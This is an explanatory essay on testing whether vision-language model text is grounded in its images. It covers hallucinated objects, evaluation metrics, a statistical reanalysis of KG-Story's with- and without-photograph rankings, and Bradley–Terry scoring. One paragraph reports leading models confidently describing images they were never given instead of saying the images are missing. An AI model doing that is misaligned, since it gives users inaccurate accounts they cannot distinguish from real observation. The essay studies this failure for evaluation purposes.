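# Testing whether generated text is grounded in its images: human rank comparisons with and without the images

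## What it means for text to be grounded in an image

Vision-language models take images and text as input and write text. People use them to caption photographs, answer questions about pictures, draft radiology reports and tell stories about photo albums. Their output is grounded when the images the model received support its content. It is not enough for the content to be typical of the subject. Text can read well and suit its topic even when little of it is true of the images, and a reader who sees only the text may be unable to tell.

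A clear example comes from visual storytelling, the task of writing a short story for a sequence of photographs (usually five). *Knowledge-Enriched Visual Storytelling* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared several systems on this task, including GLAC, the strongest earlier system. For one sequence, GLAC wrote about a family enjoying a Christmas party, with a snow-covered tree, some beautiful trees, excited children and, in the last sentence, a happy baby. This is fine as a Christmas story, if a little dull. But each sentence goes with one photograph, and Hsu and colleagues point out that there is no snow in the second photograph, no children in the fourth and no baby in the fifth.

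GLAC's story is set at Christmas, which may well be right, since a person who wrote a story for the same photographs also chose Christmas. That person described a visit to family in the country and mentioned bare trees and a dog. The story Hsu and colleagues prefer, which their own system generated, includes the trees and the dog but calls the event a wedding reception. A text can therefore be right about the objects and doubtful about the event, or the other way round, so grounding has to hold for each claim separately.

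Fluency, plausibility and faithfulness are different properties that are easy to confuse. Fluency is how well a text reads as language, whether or not it is true. Plausibility is how likely the text seems to someone who has not seen the images. Faithfulness is the absence of statements that the images contradict or do not support. GLAC's story is fluent and plausible but not faithful. Evaluators now learn very little from fluency in particular. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) scored 2,500 captions on a five-point scale and deducted only 0.01 points on average for language problems.

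The snow probably came from GLAC's language prior, which is what the model expects from text patterns alone and can use in place of the image. This is a guess, because Hsu and colleagues did not trace the error, but the mechanism is familiar. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (Long, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana that is green in the picture. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) looks for the prior in captioning models' mistakes. The researchers trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. For a picture where a captioning model had wrongly put a fork beside a plate of broccoli, the image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining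 table, while the language model's top prediction was "fork". Across the captioning systems they tested, those that invented more objects tended to make mistakes that resembled the language model's predictions.

### Four faults

A text can contradict its images, add details they do not show, leave out what matters, or be so vague that it would fit almost any image.

Contradiction of the image is the easiest grounding failure to recognise. In the study by Kasai and colleagues, a captioning system described a photograph of an otter with two frisbees as a dog playing with a frisbee. Misreading text in the image is also a contradiction, though the annotation scheme in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026) gives it a separate class, with the example of an answer about "SHOP" when the sign reads "STOP".

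For additions like GLAC's baby, the same scheme has a simple rule. The annotator marks a thing as invented if it is not in the image, and chooses another class if it is there but the text describes it wrongly. The rule works well for whole objects in plain view, but less well at the edge of the frame. Kasai and colleagues had a caption of a little girl drying her hair "on a couch", but the photograph leaves it unclear what she is sitting on, so the couch is possible but not certain. They took off one point for accuracy, compared with two for the dog with its single frisbee. Relations between objects can also be additions. A system that Hsu and colleagues built wrote a sensible sentence about a bus on a bridge next to an old building, but the photographs do not show the three in that arrangement.

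Omissions need a separate check because a text can leave out important content even when every word is true. Two machine captions in the Kasai study accurately describe a red fire hydrant spraying water on a street, but miss the rainbow in the spray, which the human caption mentions. Kasai and colleagues gave each caption two main scores from 1 to 5: precision, for the accuracy of what it states, and recall, for how much of the salient content it covers. The hydrant captions got 5 for precision and 3 for recall. Annotators for *PoSh* (2025), a study of detailed image descriptions, also separate the two by marking mistakes in the generated description and then marking the details in a correct description that the generated one lacks. Judges will not always agree on which details are salient.

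A vague description omits so much that no particular missing detail stands out. Kasai and colleagues give the example "there is something on something", which gets 5 for precision and 1 for recall. GLAC produced a similarly vague story, in which the kids have a great time at a party and the sentence "they had a lot of fun" then appears three times. An evaluation that only counts false statements will reward such text, because text that claims little is unlikely to claim anything false. Kasai and colleagues suggest asking what image a caption would lead a reader to imagine. If it allows many images quite unlike the real one, recall should be low. *When More Words Say Less* (2026) applies a similar idea. A matching model scores a description against its own image and 4,999 others, and the rank of its own image measures how specific the description is. "An albacore" should do better than "a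 fish", because "a fish" also matches pictures of other fish.

### What each task permits

How closely text should keep to what an image shows depends on the kind of text, so a sentence that is a fault in a caption can be a virtue in a story. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, set a strict standard for their widely used dataset. They told caption writers to describe the important parts of the scene, but not to describe what might have happened before or afterwards, suggest what a person might say, or give anyone a proper name. The standard also varies among captions. Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*, note that a caption for accessibility has to replace the image, while a caption in a news article usually adds to it.

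Stories have much more freedom to add to what the images show. In *Visual Storytelling*, which introduced the task, Huang, Ferraro and colleagues (2016) contrast "sitting next to each other" with "having a good time". They want systems to write phrases like the second, which goes beyond the literal content of the picture. They regard a description such as "bonding" as grounded, although it draws on social relations and feelings that a viewer has to infer. In *No Metrics Are Perfect*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) print two acceptable stories for one set of photographs of a boy and a girl. In one, the children are excited about the first day of school; in the other, they have quarrelled and make up. Both stories make them brother and sister, which no photograph can show.

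Surikuchi, Fernández and Pezzelle (2024), in *Not (yet) the whole story*, ask whether a story should be 100% grounded in its images, and their results suggest not. In one example, a model's story was a string of flat captions of a barbecue, yet it scored higher than the human story on their automatic measure of grounding. Five people also compared human-written stories with stories from the two models that came closest to humans in grounding, coherence and repetition. The judges preferred the human story in 46% of cases for one model and 57% for the other, and seldom preferred the model's. Some judges reported using their own knowledge of the world to distinguish creative stories from hallucinated ones.

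That leaves much to the judge's discretion, but the examples suggest a rough rule. A story may add things its photographs could not have shown, such as a feeling, a family tie or a car waiting outside the frame, but it may not contradict what they show, for example by describing snow on a tree that visibly has none.

Radiology draws the line differently. The purpose of a report is to make inferences from the findings, but the findings themselves must not be invented. Under the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, a report describes its findings and, unless it is brief, gives an impression, with a specific diagnosis where possible and alternative diagnoses where appropriate. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) defines hallucination as output that is "clinically coherent but factually incorrect", that is, plausible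 but ungrounded, and cites GPT-4V reporting fluid around the lungs on normal chest radiographs.

Omissions also matter more here. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compares a generated report with a reference report finding by finding, and records incorrect, missing and unsupported findings separately. Leaving out a routine normal finding is not an error, but leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical one if the doctor ordered the scan to rule out a clot in the lungs. Of the 13 models tested, which write reports from CT scans, most made more clinically significant errors than a stock "everything is normal" report written without looking at any scan. The models also reported more unsupported findings than correct ones.

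### Judging by people, and judging by resemblance

People judge generated text in a few standard ways. They can score each text, as they did for Kasai and colleagues, choose the better of two texts (pairwise comparison), or rank several texts from best to worst. Crowd workers ranked five stories at a time for Hsu and colleagues. A system's average rank is the mean place its texts receive.

All of this costs money, and the cheap alternative is to have a program measure how closely a text resembles a reference that a person wrote for the same image. Resemblance cannot settle whether a text is grounded, partly because an image has many good descriptions. Berger and colleagues show a picture with three valid captions, one about Lego figures in a desert, one about a pyramid with statues of kings and one about some people and a dog at an old monument. The captions share no content words. A good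 caption can therefore score badly because it describes different things in the image than the reference does.

Bad text can also score well on automatic measures. Rohrbach and colleagues compare two captions of a woman talking on a cell phone, one of which says she is sitting on a bench that does not exist. The caption with the bench scores 0.87 on CIDEr, a common measure that counts shared word sequences and gives rare ones more weight, while the correct caption scores 0.54. METEOR, another common measure, scores the correct caption higher, at 0.26 to 0.23. But METEOR can also give high scores to nonsense. Wang and colleagues trained a storytelling system to maximise it and got strings like "They were to be in the", with an average score of 40.2, while none of the proper systems in their comparison scored above 35.2.

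These examples were picked, but such errors did not cancel out over the 500 images in the Kasai study. Judges gave human captions an average of 4.56 and the best system's captions 4.25, while the CIDEr scores (multiplied by 100, as is common) were 111.5 for the human captions and 141.8 for the system's.

Carefully comparing text with a detailed reference works far better than counting shared words. For *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026), checkers looked at the images for 150 sentences labelled "contradicted" and found that 139 did conflict with the image, 8 were unclear, and 3 were true of the image and conflicted only with the reference. That is a low rate of false alarms, but the checkers needed the images to identify them.

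### Taking the image away from the judge or from the model

An evaluator who suspects that a text depends little on its images can remove the images and see what changes. The evaluator can remove them from two places, each to answer a different question.

Judges see each text with its own images (the with-image condition), with no images (no-image) or with images that belong to another item (wrong-image). The text stays the same and only the images change, so the test shows what the judges base their judgement on. For example, judges who cannot see the photographs cannot mark down GLAC's Christmas story for the missing baby. Hsu and colleagues had workers rank stories under the with-image and no-image conditions, and their system had a significant lead over GLAC only when the workers could see the photographs.

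One way to test whether a text depends on its image is to have the model answer again without the image and compare the two responses. *Mirage Probes* (2026) writes them as M(x, q) and M(∅, q), where M is the model, q the question, x the image and ∅ its absence. If both responses make the same claims, the image may have contributed nothing, but the model could also have used the image and reached the same answer it would have guessed without it.

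Models often describe an image they were not given instead of reporting that it is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other leading models of the time about images that were not provided. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time, and the wording of these descriptions did not distinguish them from descriptions of real images.

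Neither test can replace the other. If the banana in the photograph were yellow, a model that ignored the photograph and answered "yellow" would be right, and a judge who could see the image would rightly accept the answer. Only running the model without the image would hint that the answer did not depend on it. The otter caption does depend on the image, since the system probably would not have mentioned an animal and a frisbee without it, but only a judge who can see the otter can tell that the caption is wrong. An editor checking finished captions mostly needs the judge. Someone deciding whether to use the model on new photographs, some of which may show green bananas, also needs to know whether its answers depend on the image.

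## Ranking the same texts with and without the images

Ranking the same texts with and without the images comes from Hsu and colleagues, who used it in their 2020 conference paper to test KG-Story, the system that wrote about a wedding reception with a dog. KG-Story and its rivals are long out of date, so their scores don't show how well current models perform. But the published averages are detailed enough to check the paper's conclusion, and they support it less firmly than it first appears.

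KG-Story builds a story in three stages. It picks out words for each photograph, searches a knowledge graph (a large store of things and the relations between them) for a relation that links a word from one photograph to a word from the next, and then turns the words and relations into sentences. In one example, it had graduates in one photograph and diplomas in the next, found a relation about arriving, and produced a sentence with the phrase "came out to take". Hsu and colleagues tested one version with Visual Genome, a graph of relations that people labelled in photographs, one with OpenIE, a graph of relations extracted from text, and one with no graph. The story-writing stage also trained on about 98,000 stories that have no pictures, so it had plenty of material for learning to write stories that make sense without them.

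Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw a sequence of five photographs with five stories: one from each version of KG-Story, one from GLAC and one by a person. They ordered the stories "from the Best Story to the Worst Story" for ten cents a task, and five workers ranked each set. Nobody gave them a rubric, so one worker could go by the plot and another by how well the sentences matched the photographs. Hsu and colleagues then removed the photographs and ran the comparison again. These are the average ranks, where 1 is best and 5 is worst:

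| Story | With photographs | Without photographs |
|---|---|---|
| GLAC | 3.053 | 3.054 |
| KG-Story, no graph | 3.152 | 3.285 |
| KG-Story, OpenIE | 2.975 | 3.049 |
| KG-Story, Visual Genome | 2.975 | 2.990 |
| Human | 2.846 | 2.621 |

All the averages are close to 3, the middle rank, so every kind of story was often ranked above the others and often below them. With photographs, the two graph versions both average 2.975, but the Visual Genome stories took more first places and more last places than the OpenIE stories.

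Hsu and colleagues concentrate on KG-Story and GLAC. They report that KG-Story ranked significantly better than GLAC with the photographs (2.97 to 3.05), but that the two were comparable without them (3.04 to 3.05). They infer that KG-Story's stories fit the photographs better, which is reasonable given mistakes like those in GLAC's Christmas story.

However, the 3.04 comes from the OpenIE version, which averaged 3.049. The Visual Genome version averaged 2.990 without photographs and kept most of its lead. The paper's closing section cites the no-photograph ranking as evidence that KG-Story's stories are "still better" than GLAC's without the images. The table supports either result, depending on the version, but a lead that remains without the photographs is poor evidence that the photographs caused it.

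### The change in the lead

The inference requires KG-Story's lead over GLAC to be larger with photographs than without. Hsu and colleagues found that the lead with photographs was significant and observed that the lead without them was small, but they did not test the difference between the two leads. This mistake is common and easy to make, because a result just inside the threshold for significance and another just outside it can be almost the same size.

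The quantity to test is the image effect, the change in a system's standing against its rivals when judges see the images. It is a difference between two differences. For the OpenIE version and GLAC, the lead is GLAC's average rank minus OpenIE's:

- with photographs, 3.053 − 2.975 = 0.078
- without photographs, 3.054 − 3.049 = 0.005
- image effect, 0.078 − 0.005 = 0.073

The arithmetic above and below is not in the KG-Story paper. It uses only the published averages and some assumptions about the rankings behind them.

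The five ranks in a task always add up to 15, so one story's rank can't change unless another's does. Suppose every worker moved one story from first place to last after seeing from the photographs that it was false. The other four would each rise by one place, although nobody had changed their opinion of them. In the experiment, the human average got worse by 0.225 when workers saw the photographs, so the four machine averages had to improve by about the same amount in total. An even split would have improved each by about 0.056, but GLAC's average improved by 0.001.

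Hsu and colleagues remark that GLAC's ranking stayed the same, but the human stories fell while the other machine stories rose, so the photographs may still have made a difference to GLAC. This mildly supports the researchers' idea, though whether it is more than luck depends on how much such averages vary by chance.

If workers ranked at random, each story would be equally likely to receive any rank from 1 to 5, and the variance of its rank would be 2. The five ranks have a fixed sum, so any two of them are negatively correlated, with a covariance of −0.5. The difference between two ranks in a task therefore has a variance of 2 + 2 + (2 × 0.5) = 5. Averaged over 2,500 rankings, the variance is 5/2,500 = 0.002, so the standard error is about 0.045. The image effect compares two such leads from separate studies, which doubles the variance and raises the standard error to about 0.063. The workers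 did not rank at random, but every average is close enough to 3 for the assumption to be adequate for a rough check.

By convention, an effect has to be about twice its standard error before researchers treat it as clear. For each story's lead over GLAC, the results are:

| Story | Lead with photographs | Lead without | Image effect | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Story, OpenIE | 0.078 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 1.2 |
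| KG-Story, Visual Genome | 0.078 | 0.064 | 0.014 | 0.2 |
| KG-Story, no graph | −0.099 | −0.231 | 0.132 | 2.1 |
| Human | 0.207 | 0.433 | −0.226 | −3.6 |

Neither graph version shows a clear image effect, and neither does their average (0.044, with a standard error of 0.055). The version without a graph has the largest gain on GLAC, but it ranked last both with and without the images, which makes it a poor example of good grounding. Its gain of 2.1 standard errors would just count as clear if it were the only comparison, but it is the largest of three.

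Even the lead with photographs is borderline. Hsu and colleagues used an unpaired t-test, which treats the two systems' ranks as if they came from separate groups of tasks. If the ranks were random, that test would have a standard error of 0.040, which puts the lead of 0.078 at 1.95 standard errors, just below the usual threshold of 1.96. But the ranks came from the same tasks, and a worker who ranked one story first could not also rank the other first. The correct standard error is 0.045, which reduces the lead to 1.74 standard errors.

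*Plot and Rework* (Hsu, Chu and colleagues, 2021), a later study, makes this part of the result more believable. Workers ranked stories from four systems, with five workers for each of 250 sets. KG-Story's average rank was 2.49 and GLAC's was 2.61, a lead of 2.3 standard errors by the same calculation for four stories and 1,250 rankings. So KG-Story probably did beat GLAC when people could see the photographs, but the evidence that it won because of the photographs is much weaker.

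### How many rankings were there?

The standard error of 0.063 assumes 2,500 rankings in each condition. The KG-Story paper reports that number for the ranking with photographs but gives none for the ranking without them. Two later papers that reused the data provide some evidence about the missing number. *Plot and Rework*, by Hsu and colleagues, describes two experiments of 500 photo sequences each, with five workers per sequence, for 5,000 rankings in all. *Learning to Rank Visual Stories from Human Ranking Data*, by Hsu, Chu and colleagues (2022), likewise lists two evaluations, 1,000 tasks and five stories per task.

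Two experiments of 2,500 rankings would match the two conditions, but neither paper confirms that one of the experiments hid the photographs. The 2021 paper names AREL as the rival system, where the KG-Story paper names GLAC. The 2022 paper describes tasks with the photographs at the top of the page. These differences may be slips or simplifications in describing someone else's data, or the second experiment may have been something other than the condition without photographs.

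The conclusions do not depend much on the number of rankings made without photographs. Even if that number were unlimited, the 2,500 rankings made with photographs would leave a standard error of 0.045, and the OpenIE version's image effect would be only 1.6 standard errors. If there were only 500 rankings without photographs, the fall in the human lead would still be about two standard errors.

The calculation also treats all 2,500 rankings as independent, although five workers ranked each set of stories. Workers who read the same stories agree to some extent, so a fifth ranking of one set adds less information than a first ranking of a new set. The 2022 paper pools rankings from KG-Story and two later studies and breaks them into pairs of stories. Workers split three to two on 53% of the pairs, split four to one on 30%, and were unanimous on 17%. If they had chosen at random, the figures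 would have been about 62%, 31% and 6%. Two workers picked at random would agree on a pair about 56% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

Agreement at that level would increase the standard error of a lead by roughly a fifth. The increase for an image effect would be smaller if the same stories appeared in both conditions, because a story that everyone likes raises both averages, so its effect partly cancels out. Calculating an exact figure would require the individual rankings. The project's code repository, zychen423's *KE_VIST*, contains the code and the generated stories but no rankings. It includes the stories from all three versions, so a new group of workers could rank them again.

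### Why did the human stories lose ground?

Showing judges the photographs affected the rankings of the human stories most, which Hsu and colleagues do not discuss. The human stories' lead over GLAC fell by about half, from 0.433 without the photographs to 0.207 with them. This is odd because people wrote these stories while looking at the photographs, whereas GLAC mentioned a baby that was not in them.

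The researchers note that the human stories did not win by much in either condition. They attribute this partly to the quality of their own system's stories and partly to the missing rubric, since some people may value an interesting plot above a focused description. The missing rubric could explain a small lead, but not the change between conditions, because it was missing in both.

The human lead with photographs is also smaller than in other studies. *Visual Storytelling via Predicting Anchor Word Embeddings in the Stories* (2020) reports that crowd workers much preferred human stories to those of two models. In the comparison by Surikuchi and colleagues, judges who saw the photographs preferred the two models' stories to the human ones in only 16.6% and 6.2% of cases.

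The other averages moved too. The gap between the best and worst was 0.664 without photographs and 0.306 with them. Multiplying each average's distance from 3 without photographs by 0.45 comes close to reproducing all the averages with photographs. This rule predicts 2.83 for the human stories, whose actual average was 2.85, and 3.13 for the version without a graph, whose actual average was 3.15. The worst miss is the OpenIE version, at 3.02 instead of 2.98. A chi-squared test of all five misses gives about 3.6 on three degrees of freedom, which is unremarkable.

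The photographs may have brought the ranks closer together. That would explain why the human stories fell and why the version without a graph, which had the most room to rise, gained. KG-Story's result would then need no special explanation. The rule does not prove that this happened, since a small but real advantage for KG-Story would be hard to see in the same data. It does mean that an evaluator has to find out what brought the ranks together before drawing strong conclusions from any one system's change in rank.

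One explanation is that human writers invent details that read well alone but seem doubtful next to the photographs. In the KG-Story paper, the human story for pictures of a costume party is about New Year's Eve, with party gear, beer and a countdown that starts at 11:59. The human story for pictures of a city at night adds a carnival with food vendors. These stories have a plot, which the machine stories mostly lack. A worker who sees only the text has no reason to object to the invented details, but one who also sees the photographs may notice that there is no carnival in them.

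The machine results fit this explanation in one respect. If judges with photographs punish additions, the version that adds most should gain least when the photographs appear. The version without a graph gained 0.133 in average rank, the OpenIE version 0.074 and the Visual Genome version 0.015, so the gains shrank as the versions became freer to add things. Only the Visual Genome version could link two photographs through a third thing that was in neither, and Hsu and colleagues found that these longer links were especially likely to bring in things the photographs did not show. Still, the largest and smallest gains differ by only about 1.9 standard errors, and three numbers can easily form a pattern by chance.

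There is also evidence against the explanation. For the 2022 paper, Hsu and colleagues labelled the errors in 200 stories and compared them with the workers' rankings. Naming an object that was not in the photographs had almost no correlation with rank (−0.07). Getting the event wrong had a stronger correlation (−0.19), and writing nonsense had the strongest (−0.31). Such judges might mark a story down for describing the wrong party, but probably not for adding a few vendors. The judges in the study by Surikuchi and colleagues could also see the photographs, and they did not turn against the human stories, which suggests that they tolerated a good deal of invention.

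A second explanation is that the photographs made the task harder. Workers had to read five stories, look at five pictures and keep track of which sentence went with which picture. They were paid ten cents, which is six dollars an hour for someone who spends a minute on the task, so they had a good reason to hurry. Careless rankings are close to random, and random rankings pull every average towards 3 by the same proportion. The table looks consistent with this.

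This explanation requires a lot of carelessness. To shrink every distance to 45% of its former size, more than half of the rankings with photographs would have to be random while the rest stayed as they were without them. That is possible on a crowd-work site, but a milder explanation seems more likely. The photographs give workers a second thing to judge. If workers disagree about how well the stories fit the photographs, or see little difference in fit, the differences in writing affect the rankings less. The average ranks would then move closer together even if every worker paid attention.

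Researchers can measure whether one condition is harder than another, as *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) did for people who rated the same responses as audio or as text. The two interfaces had the same layout and rating scales, except that the audio version added sound and a question about its quality. Audio trials took much longer, at 136 seconds against 79 for text, but people rated the two about equally difficult (2.50 and 2.45 out of 5) and failed attention checks about as often. The researchers concluded that audio took more time but no extra effort. The same measurements for KG-Story would show whether the workers with photographs were struggling, or whether they had spent any time on the photographs.

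The third explanation is that different people did the ranking. Hsu and colleagues do not say whether the same workers took part both times, or whether they assigned workers to the conditions at random. The workers in the 2022 paper were adults in the United States with at least 3,000 completed tasks and a 98% approval rate. These requirements exclude beginners, but two groups that meet them can still differ in taste and patience. A few workers who take on hundreds of tasks can also shift an average by themselves.

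Of the three explanations, a change in the task seems to account best for the flattening, because it predicts that all the averages will shrink together. Invented detail may well have contributed to the human stories' fall. It is hard to tell whether the use of different workers mattered, and an evaluator would do better to remove that possibility beforehand by assigning workers at random. To test the effect of invented detail directly, someone could mark the details in each human story that its photographs do not support, then check whether the stories with the most unsupported details lose the most places when workers can see the photographs.

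### Making the comparison sound

Even a perfect version of this experiment would measure grounding only by comparing the texts with each other. The ranks might stay the same when judges see the photographs, whether all five stories are faithful or all five invent equally much. The image effect can show that one text gains more than another when judges see the images, but not that either text is true. It also needs to be read alongside the ranks, because a story can have a large image effect and still be poor. The version of KG-Story without a graph has the largest image effect of the machine stories and the worst ranks.

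Researchers can also show judges the photographs and ask about them directly. *From Image Captioning to Visual Storytelling* (2025) had ten people rank stories from seven systems, including GLAC and KG-Story, on five criteria, one of which was relevance to the images. Naming the criteria deals with the missing rubric, but judges have to separate how well a story fits the photographs from how well it reads, which they don't have to do when the photographs are hidden. Only one person ranked the stories for each of the 60 photo sequences, giving 60 rankings per criterion. By the same calculation as before, two systems would need to differ by almost 0.8 of a place for the difference to be clear.

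The analysis has to test the change between conditions, whatever task the judges are given. *Text-Only vs. Image-Aware VLM Judges for Manga Translation Evaluation* (2026) is a good model for this, although its judges are programs. One judge saw only the text and another also saw the images, and both looked for faults in the same 75 degraded translations. In the first of five runs, the judge with images detected 81.3% and the one without 58.7%. The researchers tested this difference of 22.7 percentage points directly. Nineteen cases were caught only with the images and two only without them, which is very unlikely if the images made no difference. The 95% confidence interval, which allowed for related cases, ran from 11.0 to 36.1 points. All five runs gave similar results.

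A simple method for rankings is to resample the photo sequences. The evaluator draws sequences at random, with replacement, as many as in the original study, then calculates the lead in each condition and subtracts one from the other. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a confidence interval for the image effect. Each sequence should keep all its rankings from both conditions, so that the interval reflects how far workers agree about the same stories. The test is just as necessary for Bradley–Terry scores, which estimate each system's strength from its wins and losses. It may miss small effects, since a study would need roughly 15,000 rankings in each condition to have a good chance of detecting one as small as the OpenIE version's 0.073.

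Taking the photographs away removes the judges' evidence about what is true, but it also makes their task shorter and simpler. A wrong-image condition separates these two effects, because judges have just as much to look at but the text no longer matches the photographs. If the ranks are as flat with the wrong photographs as with the right ones, the extra work is a likely cause. If a system's lead is larger with the right photographs than with the wrong ones, that is much better evidence of grounding than there was for KG-Story.

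Surikuchi, Pezzelle and Fernández (2023), in *GROOViST*, used this check on programs that score how well a story matches its photographs. They scored each photo sequence with its own story, then with five random stories from the same dataset, and kept the best of the five random scores. A measure of grounding should still score the real story higher. RoViST-VG, the one existing measure designed for grounding in visual stories, did not, and on the most widely used dataset it scored the random stories higher. It matches each noun to the part of the photographs that fits it best, and even a poor match adds to the total. Surikuchi and colleagues built a measure that subtracts points for poor matches. It scored the real stories higher than the random ones, but this result reversed when they removed the subtraction.

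People can fail this check too. If they rank the texts the same way with the right and the wrong photographs, they were probably not using the photographs. Workers who notice that nothing matches may also start ignoring the photographs and judge only the text, and then the wrong-image ranks will resemble the no-image ranks. It helps to warn everyone beforehand that some stories may not match their photographs.

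What the test can detect depends on which wrong photographs are used. If GLAC's Christmas story appears with pictures of a beach, it will rank lower just because it is about Christmas, and the test will make it look more grounded than it is. Pictures of another family's Christmas are a fairer choice, because the story's snow, excited children and happy baby might fit them just as well as they fit the original photographs, or better if the new ones include a baby.

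## Turning comparisons into scores, and how many are needed

The simplest summary of judges' choices is the win rate, the share of its comparisons that a system wins. Average rank gives the same information. A text's rank is one more than the number of texts above it, so a system with an average rank of r among N texts has a win rate of (N − r)/(N − 1). In the KG-Story experiment, the human stories had an average rank of 2.621 among five texts when judged without the photographs, so they won just under 60% of their comparisons. Win rates are easier to compare across studies, because an average rank of 2.6 means a win rate of 60% among five texts but only 20% among three.

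Both numbers depend on the opposition, and a mediocre system can win 80% of its comparisons against bad ones. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by giving each system a score, s, and estimating all the scores together. It assumes that the log-odds of text i beating text j equal the difference between their scores:

log [P(i beats j) / P(j beats i)] = s_i − s_j

The odds are wins per loss, so a win rate of 60% means odds of 1.5 and log-odds of 0.41. Equal scores give an even chance of winning, a difference of 1 gives the higher scorer a win rate of 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. A program finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) ranked captioning models this way.

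The model can compare systems that judges never compared directly. If A beats B two to one and B beats C two to one, it predicts that A will beat C four to one. But if judges prefer A to B for its plot, B to C for its detail and C to A for its accuracy, no set of scores can fit all three preferences. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that forcing such cycles onto a single scale can distort the ranking. Cycles may be more common when judges see the photographs, because they then have one more quality to weigh.

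Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, because only the differences matter. Researchers also choose the scale freely, so readers need the formula to interpret a published gap. In *MAUVE* (2021), which uses the model to rank text generators, a gap of 100 points means log-odds of 1.

### Breaking a ranking into pairs

A judge who ranks four texts in the order b, a, c, d has decided six pairs: b beats a, c and d, a beats c and d, and c beats d. A ranking of five texts gives ten pairs. The pairs within a ranking are not independent, so 500 rankings of five texts are not equivalent to 5,000 independent votes. Once a judge has put b above a and a above c, b has to be above c. Ten independent votes could come out in 1,024 ways, but only 120 of those are possible rankings.

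In a random ranking of five texts, the variance of one text's rank is 2. If the ten pairs were independent, it would be 1, since each text takes part in four pairs and each pair contributes ¼. An analyst who treats the pairs as separate votes will therefore get standard errors that are too small by a factor of about 1.4. For N texts the factor is √((N + 1)/3), which is 1.15 for three texts and 1.9 for ten.

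One safe method is to keep only pairs with no text in common, such as a against b and c against d, but this discards most of the data. Modelling the whole ranking is better. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry, assumes that the judge picks the best text, then the best of those left, and so on, with higher-scoring texts more likely to be picked each time. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) describes free software that fits this model. The software accepts ties and rankings of only some of the texts, and it adds a few imaginary comparisons because a text that wins every real one would otherwise get an infinite score.

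When judges order only some of the texts, breaking their answers into pairs can make the scores wrong as well as shrink the error bars. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) explains that if every pair is weighted equally, the scores can stay wrong however much data the evaluator collects.

### One model for both conditions

To measure an image effect, the evaluator can fit the votes from both conditions together:

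log-odds that i beats j = (f_i − f_j) + c(g_i − g_j)

Here c is 1 when judges see the images and 0 when they don't. The f scores measure how much each text appeals to judges who see only the text, and the g scores measure what the images add or take away. Any logistic regression program can estimate both.

As with ordinary Bradley–Terry scores, the votes determine only differences in g, so analysts usually set one system's g to zero and measure the others against it. It helps to use a system whose descriptions someone has already checked against the images, because the other systems are then measured from a known starting point.

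Suppose judges compare systems A and B on 600 pairs of texts in each condition, with one vote per pair. These numbers are invented:

| | A wins | B wins | A's win rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without images | 330 | 270 | 55% | 0.20 |
| With images | 240 | 360 | 40% | −0.41 |

The difference in f is 0.20, and the difference in g is −0.41 − 0.20 = −0.61. The standard error of the difference in g, calculated from the four counts, is √(1/330 + 1/270 + 1/240 + 1/360) = 0.12. The difference is about five times its standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.84 to −0.38. This corresponds to a fall of 15 points in A's win rate, give or take about 6.

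If the evaluator assigned judges to the conditions at random, this is strong evidence that seeing the images shifted their preference from A to B. Judges slightly preferred A's texts without the images and clearly preferred B's with them. The likely reason is that B's texts fit the images better, but the votes do not prove it. The images might have made judges favour plain description over storytelling, even where A's stories did not contradict the images. The votes also do not show that B's texts are true.

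### Noise that looks like an image effect

Noisier judging can also change the log-odds. Suppose A wins 70% of comparisons without images, which is log-odds of 0.85. If seeing the photographs makes judges twice as erratic but favours neither system, the log-odds halve to 0.42 and A's win rate falls to 60%. In the model, this would appear as an image effect of −0.42 against A. Noisier judging could also explain why the KG-Story ranks all moved towards the middle when workers saw the photographs.

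Sociologists know the problem from *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups* (Allison, 1999). In data on biochemists' careers, each extra article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women. The difference was significant by the usual test, but not once Allison allowed for the possibility that unmeasured influences on promotion varied more among the women.

Noise alone cannot explain the reversal in the invented example, because it moves win rates towards 50% but not past it. Allison also notes that a change of sign needs another explanation. But noise could still distort the size of the effect, and in many studies the same system wins and only its margin changes.

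Allison's remedy is to find something whose real influence should be the same in both groups and use it to estimate the noise. In an image study, this could be a pair of texts that make identical claims, one well written and one clumsy. If judges choose the well-written text 80% of the time without images and 70% with them, the log-odds of choosing it shrink to 61% of their size without images. A's lead of 0.20 should then shrink to 0.12 even if the images favour neither system, which leaves an image effect of −0.53 instead of −0.61. The shrinkage might occur because judges paid more attention to the photographs and less to the writing, rather than because they became careless. The correction is useful either way, because it estimates how much A's better writing still counts when judges see the images.

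Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, think researchers worry about this too much, because the noise matters only to someone who wants to measure a hidden quantity behind the choices. A fall from 55% to 40% is a real change in how people vote, and an editor who wants to know which captions readers will prefer beside the pictures can use that result as it is. For someone who wants to know which captions are better grounded, grounding is the hidden quantity. In such cases Kuha and Mills advise measuring the quantity better, which for captions means checking their claims.

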